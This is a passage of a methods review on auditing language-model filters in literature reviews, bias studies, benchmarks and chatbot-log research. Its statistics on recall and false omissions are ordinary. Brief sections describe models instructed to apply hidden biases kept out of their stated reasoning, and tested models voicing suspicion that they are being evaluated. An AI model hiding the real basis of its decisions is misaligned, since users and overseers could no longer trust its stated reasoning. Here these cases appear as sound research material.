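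### Searching for rare items

Even when checkers can't see the filter's verdict, they may overlook relevant discards. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and in the running example only about one discard in 90 is relevant.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. Using the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If three people each independently spot a target with probability p, the majority spots it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

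*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of letters, medical scans and airport baggage. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. People's ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices.

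In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues report an experiment with 60 people and attribute missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter checking sessions might help.

All of this evidence comes from images, and the effect could go the other way for text. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time and never learned whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. A discard audit is much like that task, so checkers might call too many borderline discards relevant, which would make the filter look worse than it is. Dimm feared the opposite, that legal reviewers would call too few relevant. Without a test on the material in question, researchers can't assume that their checkers' errors make the filter look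 worse rather than better.

### When the reference itself is uncertain

Even independent, attentive checkers can disagree about what is relevant. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines studies that relate a label, such as whether a television advertisement tells a story, to some outcome. Random disagreement between human raters shrinks the estimated effect to the true effect multiplied by the ratings' reliability. If the true effect is 10 and reliability is 0.6, human labels give an estimate of about 6. Correcting the model's labels towards the human ones also moves the estimate towards 6, and collecting more human labels only brings it closer to 6 rather than 10.

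The paper tests this on 10,489 advertisements and finds that uncorrected model labels sometimes come closer to the likely true effect than human labels do. Researchers would have trouble recognising these cases with the usual accuracy checks. Having a second person independently rate the same advertisements can help, because what the two ratings have in common should reflect the advertisement rather than either person's slips. But this assumes that the two people don't share misunderstandings.

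The written instructions also determine what counts as correct. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) revised their guidelines and then had people relabel short sentences for what they revealed about the speaker. For the speaker's gender, agreement between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which a model had disagreed with the old labels, so these figures exaggerate the change. Still, clarifying the criteria could considerably change a filter's measured recall, even if the filter stays the same.

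Some criteria have no single right answer, however clearly they are defined. In data that Mehrotra and colleagues analysed, men rated online comments as more offensive than women did, and ratings also differed by age. When the researchers used GPT-5.2's ratings alone to estimate each age group's average, the confidence intervals contained the group's actual average only 12% of the time. Asking the model to answer as a member of the group raised this to 13%, while correcting its ratings with human labels raised it to 95%. A team that filters for offensive comments could report recall separately for different groups of checkers, because a single figure based on one checker's labels measures how well the filter matches that person.

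### Keeping the check independent

The simplest remedy is to hide the filter's decision from the people checking it, as Mughal and Bilal did when they screened records for their review. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is good evidence that this changes the labels people assign, and it showed no sign that labeling takes longer when the decision is hidden.

Hiding the model's verdict from the start is much easier than showing afterwards that seeing it did no harm. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used a model to decide whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, and compared its decisions with 201 human judgements made on a form that showed the model's verdict. In a second round with the verdict hidden, 95% of the 59 items covered got the same label. But the catalogue entries on the form had also changed between the rounds, and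 Ravikumar calculates that the test had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. He therefore doesn't claim that the verdict had no influence.

An earlier round had a more basic flaw, because the form listed only possible matches that the matching program under test had found. The checker therefore couldn't find any match the program had missed. The program's recall was measured at exactly 100% on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes, and Ravikumar threw those labels away. A discard audit would have the same flaw if checkers saw only a model's summary of each item, because the summary might omit the passage that made the item relevant.

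Hiding the verdict achieves little if checkers know that every item they see is a discard, so Dimm recommends sampling retained items too. Mixing them in also makes relevant items less rare. In the running example, adding 200 random retained items to 200 discards raises the share of relevant items from about 1% to about 23%.

The closest evidence for mixing comes from a field experiment by Epping and colleagues with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled cell images were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had got those right. When a fifth of the known images were also cancerous, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the known images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Some users estimated probabilities instead of answering yes or no, and the researchers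 used the known images to adjust for their tendency to guess too low. When a fifth of the known images were cancerous, averaging nine adjusted estimates and adjusting the average again cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

Researchers can also plant items they already know are relevant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other letter.

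This is a problem for discard audits, because the obvious items to plant are ones that the filter kept and people confirmed as relevant. The filter already keeps items of this kind, so planting them may not help people notice the kinds of relevant item it discards. Items that the filter missed in an earlier test, or that people found through citation searching, should work better.

A team can also use planted items to estimate how many relevant items its checkers miss. To make a quarter of the items relevant, as in the experiment with the letter T, the team would have to add about 64 relevant items to a sample of 200 discards. If checkers find 48 of the 64, their recall is about 75%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 85%. If they also find 2 relevant items among the real discards, adjusting for the ones they probably overlooked lowers the filter's estimated recall from 81% to 77%. This adjustment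 is too small if the planted items are easier to recognise than the relevant items the filter discarded.

A second independent checker is the more familiar safeguard. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. However, Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether a second reader helps with rare targets. How the team combines the two judgements matters a lot. If each checker spots 49% of the relevant items, as in the experiment with the students, two independent checkers would spot 74% between them, as long as the team looks again at everything either of them flags. The real gain will be smaller, because people tend to overlook the same difficult items.

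### Using the model to catch human mistakes

Hiding the model's answer can mean that people miss something it detected. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 scans for bleeding in the brain. The AI programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of these, but the other 8 would have gone unnoticed without the programs. Nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had marked negative, so the number of bleeds that all of them missed is unknown.

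A team can get this benefit by revealing the model's answer only after people have recorded their own. Gao and colleagues did this, and a senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between the annotator and the model. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues report that the models helped to find overlooked cases, but they didn't measure whether answering first kept people from moving towards the model's view.

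However, reviewing only the disagreements biases the measurement. With yes-or-no labels, a person who changes their mind about a disagreement always moves to the model's answer, so the measured error rate can only fall. Suppose blind checkers mark 4 of 200 discards as relevant, then see the filter's verdict and withdraw 2. The filter's estimated recall rises from 69% to 81%. Some of that rise may come from checkers correcting their mistakes, and some from deferring to the filter. Teams should therefore keep the first judgements and report both recall estimates.

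In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) tried to reduce deference by showing people two conflicting model answers instead of one suggestion. In a test on 380 fields from an old French medical directory, one checker accidentally left a whole entry blank, and comparison with a second team, made up of models and a person, exposed the mistake. Yi didn't measure deference, and no person checked the fields on which the models agreed. A third person could settle disagreements between a checker and a model without knowing which answer came from the model. If that person also reviews a random sample of the items on which the two agreed, the team can find errors that both made.

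## Case reports: published studies that filtered with a model

In two recent literature reviews, a language model discarded most of the records and people then read a random sample of the discards, so readers can estimate how many relevant records each filter may have discarded. Several studies of AI systems also relied on model filters, but the checks mostly covered the retained items or a few clear examples.

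### RAND's review of opioid policy

RAND, an American policy institute, used GPT-4 to help update a review of studies that evaluate opioid policies. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* (Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model screened the titles, abstracts and keywords of 43,480 articles and recommended discarding 41,742 (96%). People then read the remaining 1,738 and kept 608 for further review.

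The team tested the filter twice. In the first test, GPT-4 discarded 830 of 950 articles. Two people read 150 of these discards, 50 for each level of confidence GPT-4 had stated (low, medium or high), and found one it should have kept. The team then adjusted the criteria slightly, ran GPT-4 on the whole database and drew 100 of its discards at random. Two people found no errors among them.

Rubinstein and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 wrongly discarded fewer than 1% of the articles, which they give as 417. But 417 is simply 1% of the 41,742 articles. A sample of 100 with no errors can't establish a limit that low, which would take about 300 checks with no errors. The 95% interval for the final test extends to 3.7% before rounding, or about 1,540 articles.

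The paper doesn't report recall, but readers can calculate it from the published numbers if they assume how many relevant articles GPT-4 discarded. The table also shows how often a random sample of 100 discarded articles would contain no relevant ones.

| Relevant articles among the discards | False omission rate | Recall | Chance of a clean sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 0.16% | 90% | 85% |
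| 152 | 0.36% | 80% | 69% |
| 417 | 1.0% | 59% | 37% |
| 608 | 1.5% | 50% | 23% |
| 1,540 | 3.7% | 28% | 2% |
| 4,174 | 10% | 13% | almost zero |

Even if GPT-4 had missed half of the relevant articles, the final test would have found none of them almost one time in four. The test makes a very bad filter unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one.

The team had decided in advance to accept a false omission rate of up to 10%, and the test shows that GPT-4 met this target. But that rate would have allowed more than 4,100 lost articles, nearly seven times the 608 that the review kept. Discarding the whole database would probably have met the target too, since those 608 articles are only 1.4% of the total.

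Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For the final run, Rubinstein and colleagues report 41,413 discards out of 43,142 articles, but they give the number of retained articles as 1,738 in one place and 1,728 in another. The upper limit for the final test is 5% in the abstract and 4% in the text, and only 4% matches the statistical method they name. These differences are too small to affect the conclusions, but anyone recalculating the results has to choose which figures to use.

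A miss at this stage does not always exclude an eligible study, because some of the 608 articles may have been rejected after a full reading anyway. Rubinstein and colleagues warn that their error rate may be unacceptable for a review that has to include every eligible study. They estimate that the filter saved about 30 working days of reading, assuming 20 seconds per discarded article.

At the same pace, one person could have checked about 1,900 discards in a little over ten hours. If none of them had been relevant, that would have shown a recall of at least 90%. This larger audit would have taken only a small part of the time the filter saved.

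### A review of software testing

In the software-testing review described earlier, Mughal and Bilal checked one in 10 of the records that Claude Opus 4.8 had discarded, compared with about one in 400 in the opioid review.

| | Opioid policy | Software testing |
|---|---|---|
| Items discarded | 41,742 | 2,067 |
| Discards that people read | 100 | 207 |
| Relevant items among those | 0 | 1 |
| Relevant items retained | 608 | 114 |
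| Upper limit on the false omission rate | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Most items missed | 1,540 | 55 |
| Lowest recall | 28% | 67% |

Neither paper reports the last row. The table covers all the discards, while Mughal and Bilal's upper figure of about 50 misses covers only the 1,860 discards that nobody read. As explained earlier, reweighting lowers their reported recall from 99.1% to about 92%.

The two reviews have similar upper limits on the false omission rate but very different limits on recall, mainly because the opioid review discarded 20 times as many items. The same error rate would therefore mean far more misses in that review.

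The software-testing review also had a better human check, because the screeners read discards mixed in with retained records and couldn't see the model's decisions. In the opioid review's final test, people read only discarded articles.

Mughal and Bilal deserve credit for estimating how many studies they missed and considering how those studies could change their findings. About half of the records that were read in full qualified for the review, so they expect nine missed records to mean roughly four missing studies. The finding most at risk is that just over half of the included studies (42 of 83) describe tools that judge software without a written specification of what it should do. If all four missing studies had relied on a specification, that share would fall to just under half (42 of 87).

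They did this calculation only for the central estimate. The upper end of their interval is 50 missed records, which would mean about 24 missing studies. The share of tools that need no specification could then be between 39% and 62%, compared with the reported 51%. Their broader point, that many of these tools work without a specification, would still hold.

The result also depends on how the screeners settled disagreements. When one voted to exclude a record and the other voted "maybe", they excluded it. The published agreement figures imply 29 such cases among the 385 records they read. If 5 of the 29 were discards, 24 were retained records, and all 29 counted as relevant, the sample of discards would contain 6 misses and corrected recall would be about 70%. The screeners' rule is defensible, especially since many records they kept later failed the full reading. But each sampled discard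 represents ten, so a few borderline decisions about discards can change estimated recall a great deal.

Citation searching added 29 studies to the review, but it doesn't seem to have recovered any that the model had discarded. The 29 are numbered 2246 to 2274, directly after the 2,245 database records, so they were probably new to the review. This would be mild evidence that the model discarded few relevant studies, if the citation search could have turned up a discarded record. It couldn't have if the team first removed any results that were already in its database, which is a common step.

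The 29 studies from the citation search make up more than a third of the final 83. Some may have been published after the database search, since the citation search covered another three months. But the keyword search may still have missed more of the relevant studies than the model did, and an audit of the model's discards can't find those.

### A search for hidden biases

Some pipelines use several model filters in a row. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features of an application that change a model's decision but that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on job applications, loan requests and university admissions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion.

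The search works in four steps:

1. A model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. A model writes two versions of each application that are meant to differ only in that feature. A judge model removes features whose versions differ in other ways as well.
3. GPT-5-mini reads the tested model's reasoning and decides whether it cites the feature as a reason. The pipeline drops features that the tested model cites in more than 30% of the responses checked.
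4. A statistical test decides whether the remaining features change the tested model's decisions.

Any of these steps can remove a real bias. The judge in the second step removed 42% of the proposed features. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, but a one-point difference can decide whether a feature passes if the cutoff lies between the two ratings. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have rejected some sound tests.

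For the third step, two of the researchers labelled 100 samples of reasoning, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 84. Its errors were more often flagging a feature as cited when the researchers had not, which makes the pipeline discard real hidden biases. Suppose a model cites a feature in 20% of its responses and GPT-5-mini wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The measured rate is then 32%, so the pipeline drops the feature. Running GPT-5-mini on more responses wouldn't help, because the measured rate would settle at 32%.

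Arcuschin and colleagues accept this trade-off because they care more about the credibility of the biases they report than about finding every one. That is reasonable for their main purpose, because a missed bias doesn't weaken the evidence for the ones they found.

They also directly measured how many known biases the pipeline finds, which few of the studies discussed here attempted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because the third step misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the planted feature.

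The pipeline found 34 of the 40 planted biases, a recall of 85% with a 95% interval from about 70% to 94%. The natural biases it found changed decisions by only 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The planted biases were probably stronger, since the model was following instructions, so recall for natural biases could be considerably lower.

The check provides much weaker support for comparisons between models. In the admissions test, the pipeline dropped 87% of the candidate features for Grok 4.1 Fast because it classified them as openly cited, and it found no hidden bias. Some of the difference from other models is probably real, because Grok did use applicants' backgrounds as arguments in their favour. But Grok also mentions some features without relying on them. In the loan test, for example, it called applicants' backgrounds irrelevant, and the third step sometimes counts such remarks as citing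 the feature. This mistake is most common with Grok, so the error is differential. A fair comparison would need human labels for each model's reasoning, probably more than 100 in total.

The direction of the biases is less likely to be an artefact of the filter. Every gender bias that survived favoured women (22 of 22), and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group (21 of 21). The filter could produce that pattern on its own only if it discarded biases in the opposite direction far more often. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the pipeline provides evidence that certain biases are absent, but a pipeline that tends to discard real biases can provide only weak evidence of absence.

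### Two test sets

Researchers also use model filters to choose test items for other models. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models playing survey respondents give kinder or more socially approved answers than real people do. The questions came from four sources, including the World Values Survey and the US General Social Survey. A model assigned each question to one of six kinds of bias, such as harm aversion, or labelled it neutral.

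The pipeline dropped the neutral questions immediately. Experts then checked the model's labels on the remaining ones, and doctoral researchers voted on the questions the experts approved. The final test has 406 questions. Li and colleagues don't report how many questions the model removed, so a reader can't estimate recall under different assumptions about the model's error rate.

The two rounds of human review are good evidence that the 406 questions belong in the test, but they provide no evidence about whether the neutral questions were really neutral. The experts also rejected questions when they disagreed with the model's label, so the test could have lost a suitable question because the model had put it in the wrong category. The doctoral researchers couldn't see each other's votes or the experts' decisions, but they did not classify the questions independently, because they were judging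 whether the model's label was right.

This selection could affect the size of the reported bias. Li and colleagues report an average shift towards kinder answers of 0.027, on a scale where zero means that models answer like people. Suppose the labelling model labelled questions relevant mainly when the kind answer was obvious, and dropped another 200 relevant questions on which models show no shift. The average over all 606 relevant questions would then be 0.018, a third lower.

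Nobody knows whether this happened, and the error could also go the other way. But the worry is realistic, because people found that nearly half of the rejected questions they checked for *RARE* were sound. Those questions were machine-written and judged by a different criterion, so the rate doesn't apply to survey questions.

Comparisons that use the same 406 questions are safer. For example, Li and colleagues found that the bias shrank when three models reasoned before answering. Both conditions used the same questions, so the filter can't have created the difference, although the difference might be larger or smaller on the questions that the filter removed.

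Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, examined whether their filter had distorted their test set. The study tested how well models can tell whether a Reddit comment spreads a piece of misinformation, corrects it or does neither. GPT-4o picked out likely examples of each type from 65,173 comments about three false or misleading claims. A person then reviewed these until they had confirmed 100 of each type for each claim, or 900 in total.

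GPT-4o might have selected comments that are easy for language models, which would make the tested models look better than they are. To check this, Lee and colleagues drew 900 random comments from the rest of the collection and ran BART-MNLI, an older classifier, on both sets. Its average confidence was 0.62 on the selected comments and 0.60 on the random ones. They concluded that the filter had introduced no meaningful bias.

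The comparison can't support that conclusion. With the same general labels, BART-MNLI had an F1 score of 0.33 on the selected comments, about what random guessing would achieve with three equally common types. When a classifier does no better than guessing, its confidence is a poor measure of how hard a comment is.

Besides the filter, the two sets also differ in their mix of comments. The selected set contains equal numbers of each type, while the random set has whatever mix occurs on Reddit, probably with many unrelated comments. A fair comparison would use selected and random comments of the same type. People would have had to label the random comments to make that comparison, which would also have shown what kinds of relevant comments GPT-4o had overlooked.

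Lee and colleagues also note that at least six of the seven untrained models agreed on only 25% of the selected comments. This shows that the selected comments are hard for the models, but the overlooked ones could be harder.

In the main finding, RoBERTa, a small model trained on some of these comments, had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.50 for the best language model not trained on them. It is unclear how such a bias would affect this gap. If GPT-4o favoured comments that language models find easy, the scores of the models without this training are too high, and the real gap could be larger. But RoBERTa's training and test comments had passed the same filter, so its score might also fall on unselected comments. A random sample with human labels could have settled this too.

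### Chatbot logs and agent transcripts

Researchers who study chatbot conversations often look for something rare in a very large collection. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, for signs that people misunderstood what a chatbot could do. For instance, some users asked the chatbot to read a web page or test a program, though it had no internet access and couldn't run code.

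The team looked for eight kinds of misconception and used two models to narrow down the conversations before people read any of them. Each candidate label in the table is one possible misconception in one conversation.

| Step | Who decided | Candidate labels left | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English conversations with Python code | automatic filter | | 11,429 |
| First screening | gpt-oss-120b | 2,080 | 1,712 |
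| Second screening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,039 | 957 |
| Reading and removal of duplicates and non-English text | people, with Claude Opus 4.7's labels | | 754 |

People found at least one misconception in 450 of the final 754 conversations. At least one person read each conversation that reached the last step, except four that Opus could not process. This is strong evidence about the retained conversations, although the readers could see the model's labels.

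The evidence about the discarded conversations is much weaker. The researchers had 12 clear examples, one or two for each kind of misconception, and revised their prompts until Claude Opus 4.7 found all 12. Running Opus on the whole collection would have cost about $2,000, so they tried cheaper models on the same examples. They chose gpt-oss-120b, which found all 12 in each of ten runs.

Finding all of 12 fresh examples drawn at random would show only that recall was probably above 78%. These 12 are weaker evidence, because the team had selected them for being clear and had already used them to write the prompts. The ten runs add evidence that the model is consistent on these examples, but they don't test harder ones. O'Brien and colleagues state that this is recall on the tuning set. They also note that the model's other selections varied between runs, so a second pass over the collection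 might have produced somewhat different candidates.

The second screening removed half of the candidate labels, and nobody looked at the removed ones. A later test gives some reason for concern. Three people labelled 30 conversations that had passed both screenings, and at least two of them agreed on 23 labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 11 of those 23, and Opus missed 4.

Sonnet's miss rate in this test doesn't show how often it missed cases as a filter. The team had told Sonnet to include doubtful cases when screening, while the test used stricter final definitions. The 30 conversations had also passed Sonnet's screening, so the test couldn't include any that Sonnet had wrongly removed. The researchers responded by choosing Opus for the final labelling, but they kept Sonnet's earlier decisions about which conversations people would see.

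Opus at first applied the definition of the internet misconception too literally and missed users who posted a link as reference material without explicitly telling the chatbot to open it. People noticed the error while reading the candidates, and the team revised the prompt. Opus then added the label to 105 conversations and removed it from 14, a large change for a category with 221 conversations in the final data. If one of the screening models had made the same mistake, it would have removed the conversations before anyone could read them.

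O'Brien and colleagues therefore correctly describe their counts as lower bounds, but lower bounds alone don't make comparisons between categories reliable. The gap between the internet misconception (221 conversations) and the belief that the chatbot remembers earlier sessions (8) is so large that it would probably remain under any plausible filter error. But modest differences in recall could change the order of requests to do algebra (85), run code (84) and produce images (62).

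The study also found that the chatbot explicitly said it lacked the ability in question in only 31% of the conversations with a misconception. Filter errors could affect this figure too, but perhaps without changing the conclusion that such refusals are in the minority. A reply such as "I can't open links" makes a misconception easier to spot, so the filter may have kept too many conversations with explicit refusals. If so, the true share is even lower than 31%.

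The team could have checked the filters better by taking 500 random conversations about Python programming that it had read for an earlier study and relabelling them with the final definitions. It had originally found signs of a misconception in 50 of them, but that 10% isn't comparable with the new results because the earlier study used a broader list of misconceptions, some of which the researchers later dropped because they couldn't agree on them. The 450 conversations the new study found are 3.9% of the collection, so if the filters missed nothing, the 500 should contain about 20. If people found 30 instead, the filters' recall would be about 66%, with a wide margin of error.

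AI companies can study far larger collections of their own users' conversations, and the problem grows with the size of the collection. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to screen 1.5 million conversations. If such a filter removed a million conversations and people found no errors in 300 of the discards, it could still have lost about 10,000 relevant ones. That loss would hardly matter when studying a typical feature of everyday use, but for severe harms that occur once in several thousand conversations, it could be more than the total number of cases.

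A random audit works poorly for something that rare. Researchers would probably learn more by planting known cases, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, or by checking doubtful discards at a higher rate than the rest and weighting the results accordingly.

Transcripts of AI agents raise a further difficulty, because researchers often compare filtered counts before and after changing the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, wanted to make tests of AI models more realistic, and used a judge model to detect when the tested model voiced suspicion. They chose the judge using only transcripts already flagged for suspicion, so their selection could not favour a judge that also recognised subtler remarks in unflagged transcripts.

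Missed remarks make a test look more realistic than it is. They can also make an improvement look larger, if more realistic tests lead to subtler remarks. Suppose a model expresses suspicion in 20% of transcripts both before and after a change to the test. If the judge flags 85% of the blunt remarks in the old version but only 60% of the subtler ones in the new version, the measured rate falls from 17% to 12%. To rule this out, people would need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts from each version.

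## Surveys of practice and rules for reporting

Three literature surveys offer some evidence of how often researchers leave a model's judgements unchecked, which individual cases can't show. The surveys cover model judgements in general, not filters in particular.

### How often researchers validate

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, started with 2,143 papers from eight leading social science journals, published between 2022 and September 2025. A keyword search narrowed these to 246. Two people then picked out the 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology. These papers contain 50 measurement tasks.

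| What the researchers reported | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 45 |
| Some form of validation | 42 |
| Comparison with another measure of the same concept | 39 |
| Comparison with human labels or survey answers | 30 |
| What they did with refusals and unusable answers | 21 |
| More than one kind of validation | 14 |

For the other eight tasks, spread over six papers, the researchers reported no validation at all. Five of these eight tasks produced data for a paper's main analysis. (The 39 in the table comes from the survey's text, while its chart has 38.)

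Some of the comparisons were weak. In one case, people labeled 50 of 68,000 posts. If 1% of the posts were relevant, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. For eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words. For six of these tasks, they hadn't checked that the tool worked on their material.

The figure for refusals matters because a refusal can act as a filter. One team discarded texts that had triggered the model's content filter. If offensive posts are more likely to trigger it, a study of offensive language loses some of the posts it is meant to study. Researchers can check whether removing refusals changes their results. Another team did this and found that it didn't.

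The survey includes very few tasks in which a model selected data. Desai and colleagues list three such tasks in four papers, which can't be right. Their task counts add up to 49 instead of 50, so the survey probably found four such tasks. Researchers reported no validation for one of them. The survey probably missed some filters because it covered only models that measured a social concept, which might have excluded a model that picked out articles about a particular country.

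The survey covers every matching paper its authors found in these journals, so it is good evidence of what leading journals have published. It can't show how researchers elsewhere behave, or which checks researchers did but didn't report.

Before running their replications, Baumann and colleagues surveyed advice on using language models to label social science data. They narrowed 1,592 papers to 93 that tested models on this task or gave guidance on it. Of these, 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 (56.5%) disregarded validation.

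At least 32 of the 48 papers must have measured the quality of models' labels on real data, because 77 of the 93 papers did. The 56.5% is therefore not the share of studies that used unvalidated labels. Presumably, the researchers tested models themselves but didn't tell readers to test them again on their own material. This is still a serious omission, because a model's accuracy varies so much between tasks.

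The third survey, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), covers 49 healthcare studies in which a language model graded the output of language models. Only 13 of the studies (26.5%) tested the grading model for any bias. Thirteen studies, not necessarily the same ones, involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three human evaluators.

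Most of the specific biases that researchers tested for were tendencies of the judge, such as preferring whichever answer came first (three studies) or its own output (two). Only one study tested for demographic bias. A study could therefore count as having tested for bias without measuring how many bad answers the judge accepted.

The review also shows the problem with discarding records unread. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that they screened 11,727 studies, but according to their flow diagram, a keyword filter removed 11,006 of these and left 721 for people to screen. The database search yielded 33 of the 49 studies, and the other 16 came from citations, preprints and conference proceedings. Even if people had read 300 of the removed records at random and found nothing relevant, the filter could still have removed about 110 relevant studies. The 26.5% may therefore not hold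 for all healthcare studies that use model judges.

None of these counts measures how often researchers check discarded items. Desai and colleagues recorded who had labelled the comparison data and whether the labellers agreed, but their codebook has no category for whether the sample included items the model had discarded. A team could count as having validated its filter whether it read 100 retained items or 100 randomly chosen discarded ones.

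### What the reporting rules require

PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, requires authors to describe how they selected studies, including details of any automation tools. Its flow diagram has a place for the number of records these tools removed. Readers need that number to estimate how many relevant studies a filter lost, but they cannot infer the error rate from it.

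Flemyng et al. (2025) is a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence reviews. It says review authors must report which AI tool they used, for what purpose, why they consider it sound and how they validated it. They should also describe any steps they took to verify its output, and publish their prompts, data and the output where practical. Publishing the output could help a great deal, because anyone with a list of the discarded records could audit a random sample of them if the review authors had not.

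The statement builds on a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). According to Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, RAISE first appeared in September 2024, expanded to three papers in summer 2025 and has since been updated twice. Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, checking that a tool's outputs are correct, from validation, testing whether the tool performs well enough for the review in question. They say any use of AI in screening requires validation within the review.

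The distinction matters for filters because verifying the retained records reveals nothing about the discarded ones. But Flemyng (2026) describes the rule less strictly in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, published that June. She writes that teams using any tool based on a language model must either verify its output or validate the tool within the review. A team that reads only the retained records might think it has met this requirement.

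Neither Flemyng nor Sandner and colleagues specify how to draw a validation sample, and both say the field has not agreed on how well a tool must perform. Sandner and colleagues cite 99% recall as Cochrane's requirement for replacing human screening, but Flemyng doesn't mention it.

She does give the limits for CESAR, a study in which Cochrane is testing AI tools on about 15 review updates. CESAR will stop using a screening tool if its estimated recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%. The second rule catches only clearly inadequate tools. If a tool finds 17 of 20 relevant papers, the interval runs from 62% to 97%, so the tool stays in the study. If it finds 85 of 100, the interval runs from 77% to 91%, so CESAR drops it. This is a sensible way to remove bad tools from a trial, but a team that wants to show its own filter is good enough needs to look at the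 lower end of the interval.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) lists 14 items that more than two thirds of an expert panel voted to include. One item covers human validation of the model's output, and another covers later processing, such as filtering out answers in the wrong format. An item on systematic differences in the model's behaviour did not get enough votes and is optional, though it might have prompted researchers to look for differential error.

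Fiedler's advice to measure Youden's J in each group comes closest to covering discarded items, because it requires labels for both the items the judge accepted and those it rejected. He also wants researchers to report an interval for each J. For the judge whose J was 0.09 in biology, the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so that judge may have been no better than chance. When J is this low, he advises treating every estimate more cautiously rather than switching to another correction method.

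But J alone isn't enough to work out what a filter lost. A J of 0.75 could mean a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, or the reverse. Researchers should therefore report both recall and specificity.

| Guidance | Requires a random sample of discards? | Requires an interval for recall? |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 checklist | no | no |
| Joint position statement of Cochrane and its partners | no | no |
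| RAISE, as Flemyng and Thomas and Hair describe it | not specified | no, though CESAR uses one |
| Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist | not specified | no |
| Fiedler's recommendations | not explicitly, but J requires labels on rejected items | no, the interval is for J |

A researcher could follow any of the first four without finding out how many relevant items the filter discarded. No fixed sample size would suit every filter, but a checklist could still require authors to report how many randomly sampled discards people read and how many of those were relevant.

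### Whether validation needs human labels

All of this guidance allows for human checks, but economists disagree about whether they are necessary. Ludwig and colleagues treat a human-labelled sample as the way to make a model's labels usable in an economic estimate. A methods lecture from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) likewise presents collecting human labels on a random sample as the standard solution.

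The lecture also covers the case where the only such labels come from another data set. Researchers then have to choose between two assumptions about what stays the same in both data sets, and the two are almost never true together. Teams that reuse a filter's error rates from an earlier collection face the same kind of choice.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) are more optimistic about models in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*. They tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled and found that it was generally indistinguishable from human evaluators. They also found that results did not depend on the exact prompting strategy, whereas Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the prompt could change an estimate's sign. Such broad agreement with human labels makes it more reasonable to try a model on a new task, but it doesn't show how many rare items the model will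 miss there, or whether it will miss more in one group than in another. Because the evidence comes from comparisons with human labels, it hardly shows that such labels are unnecessary.

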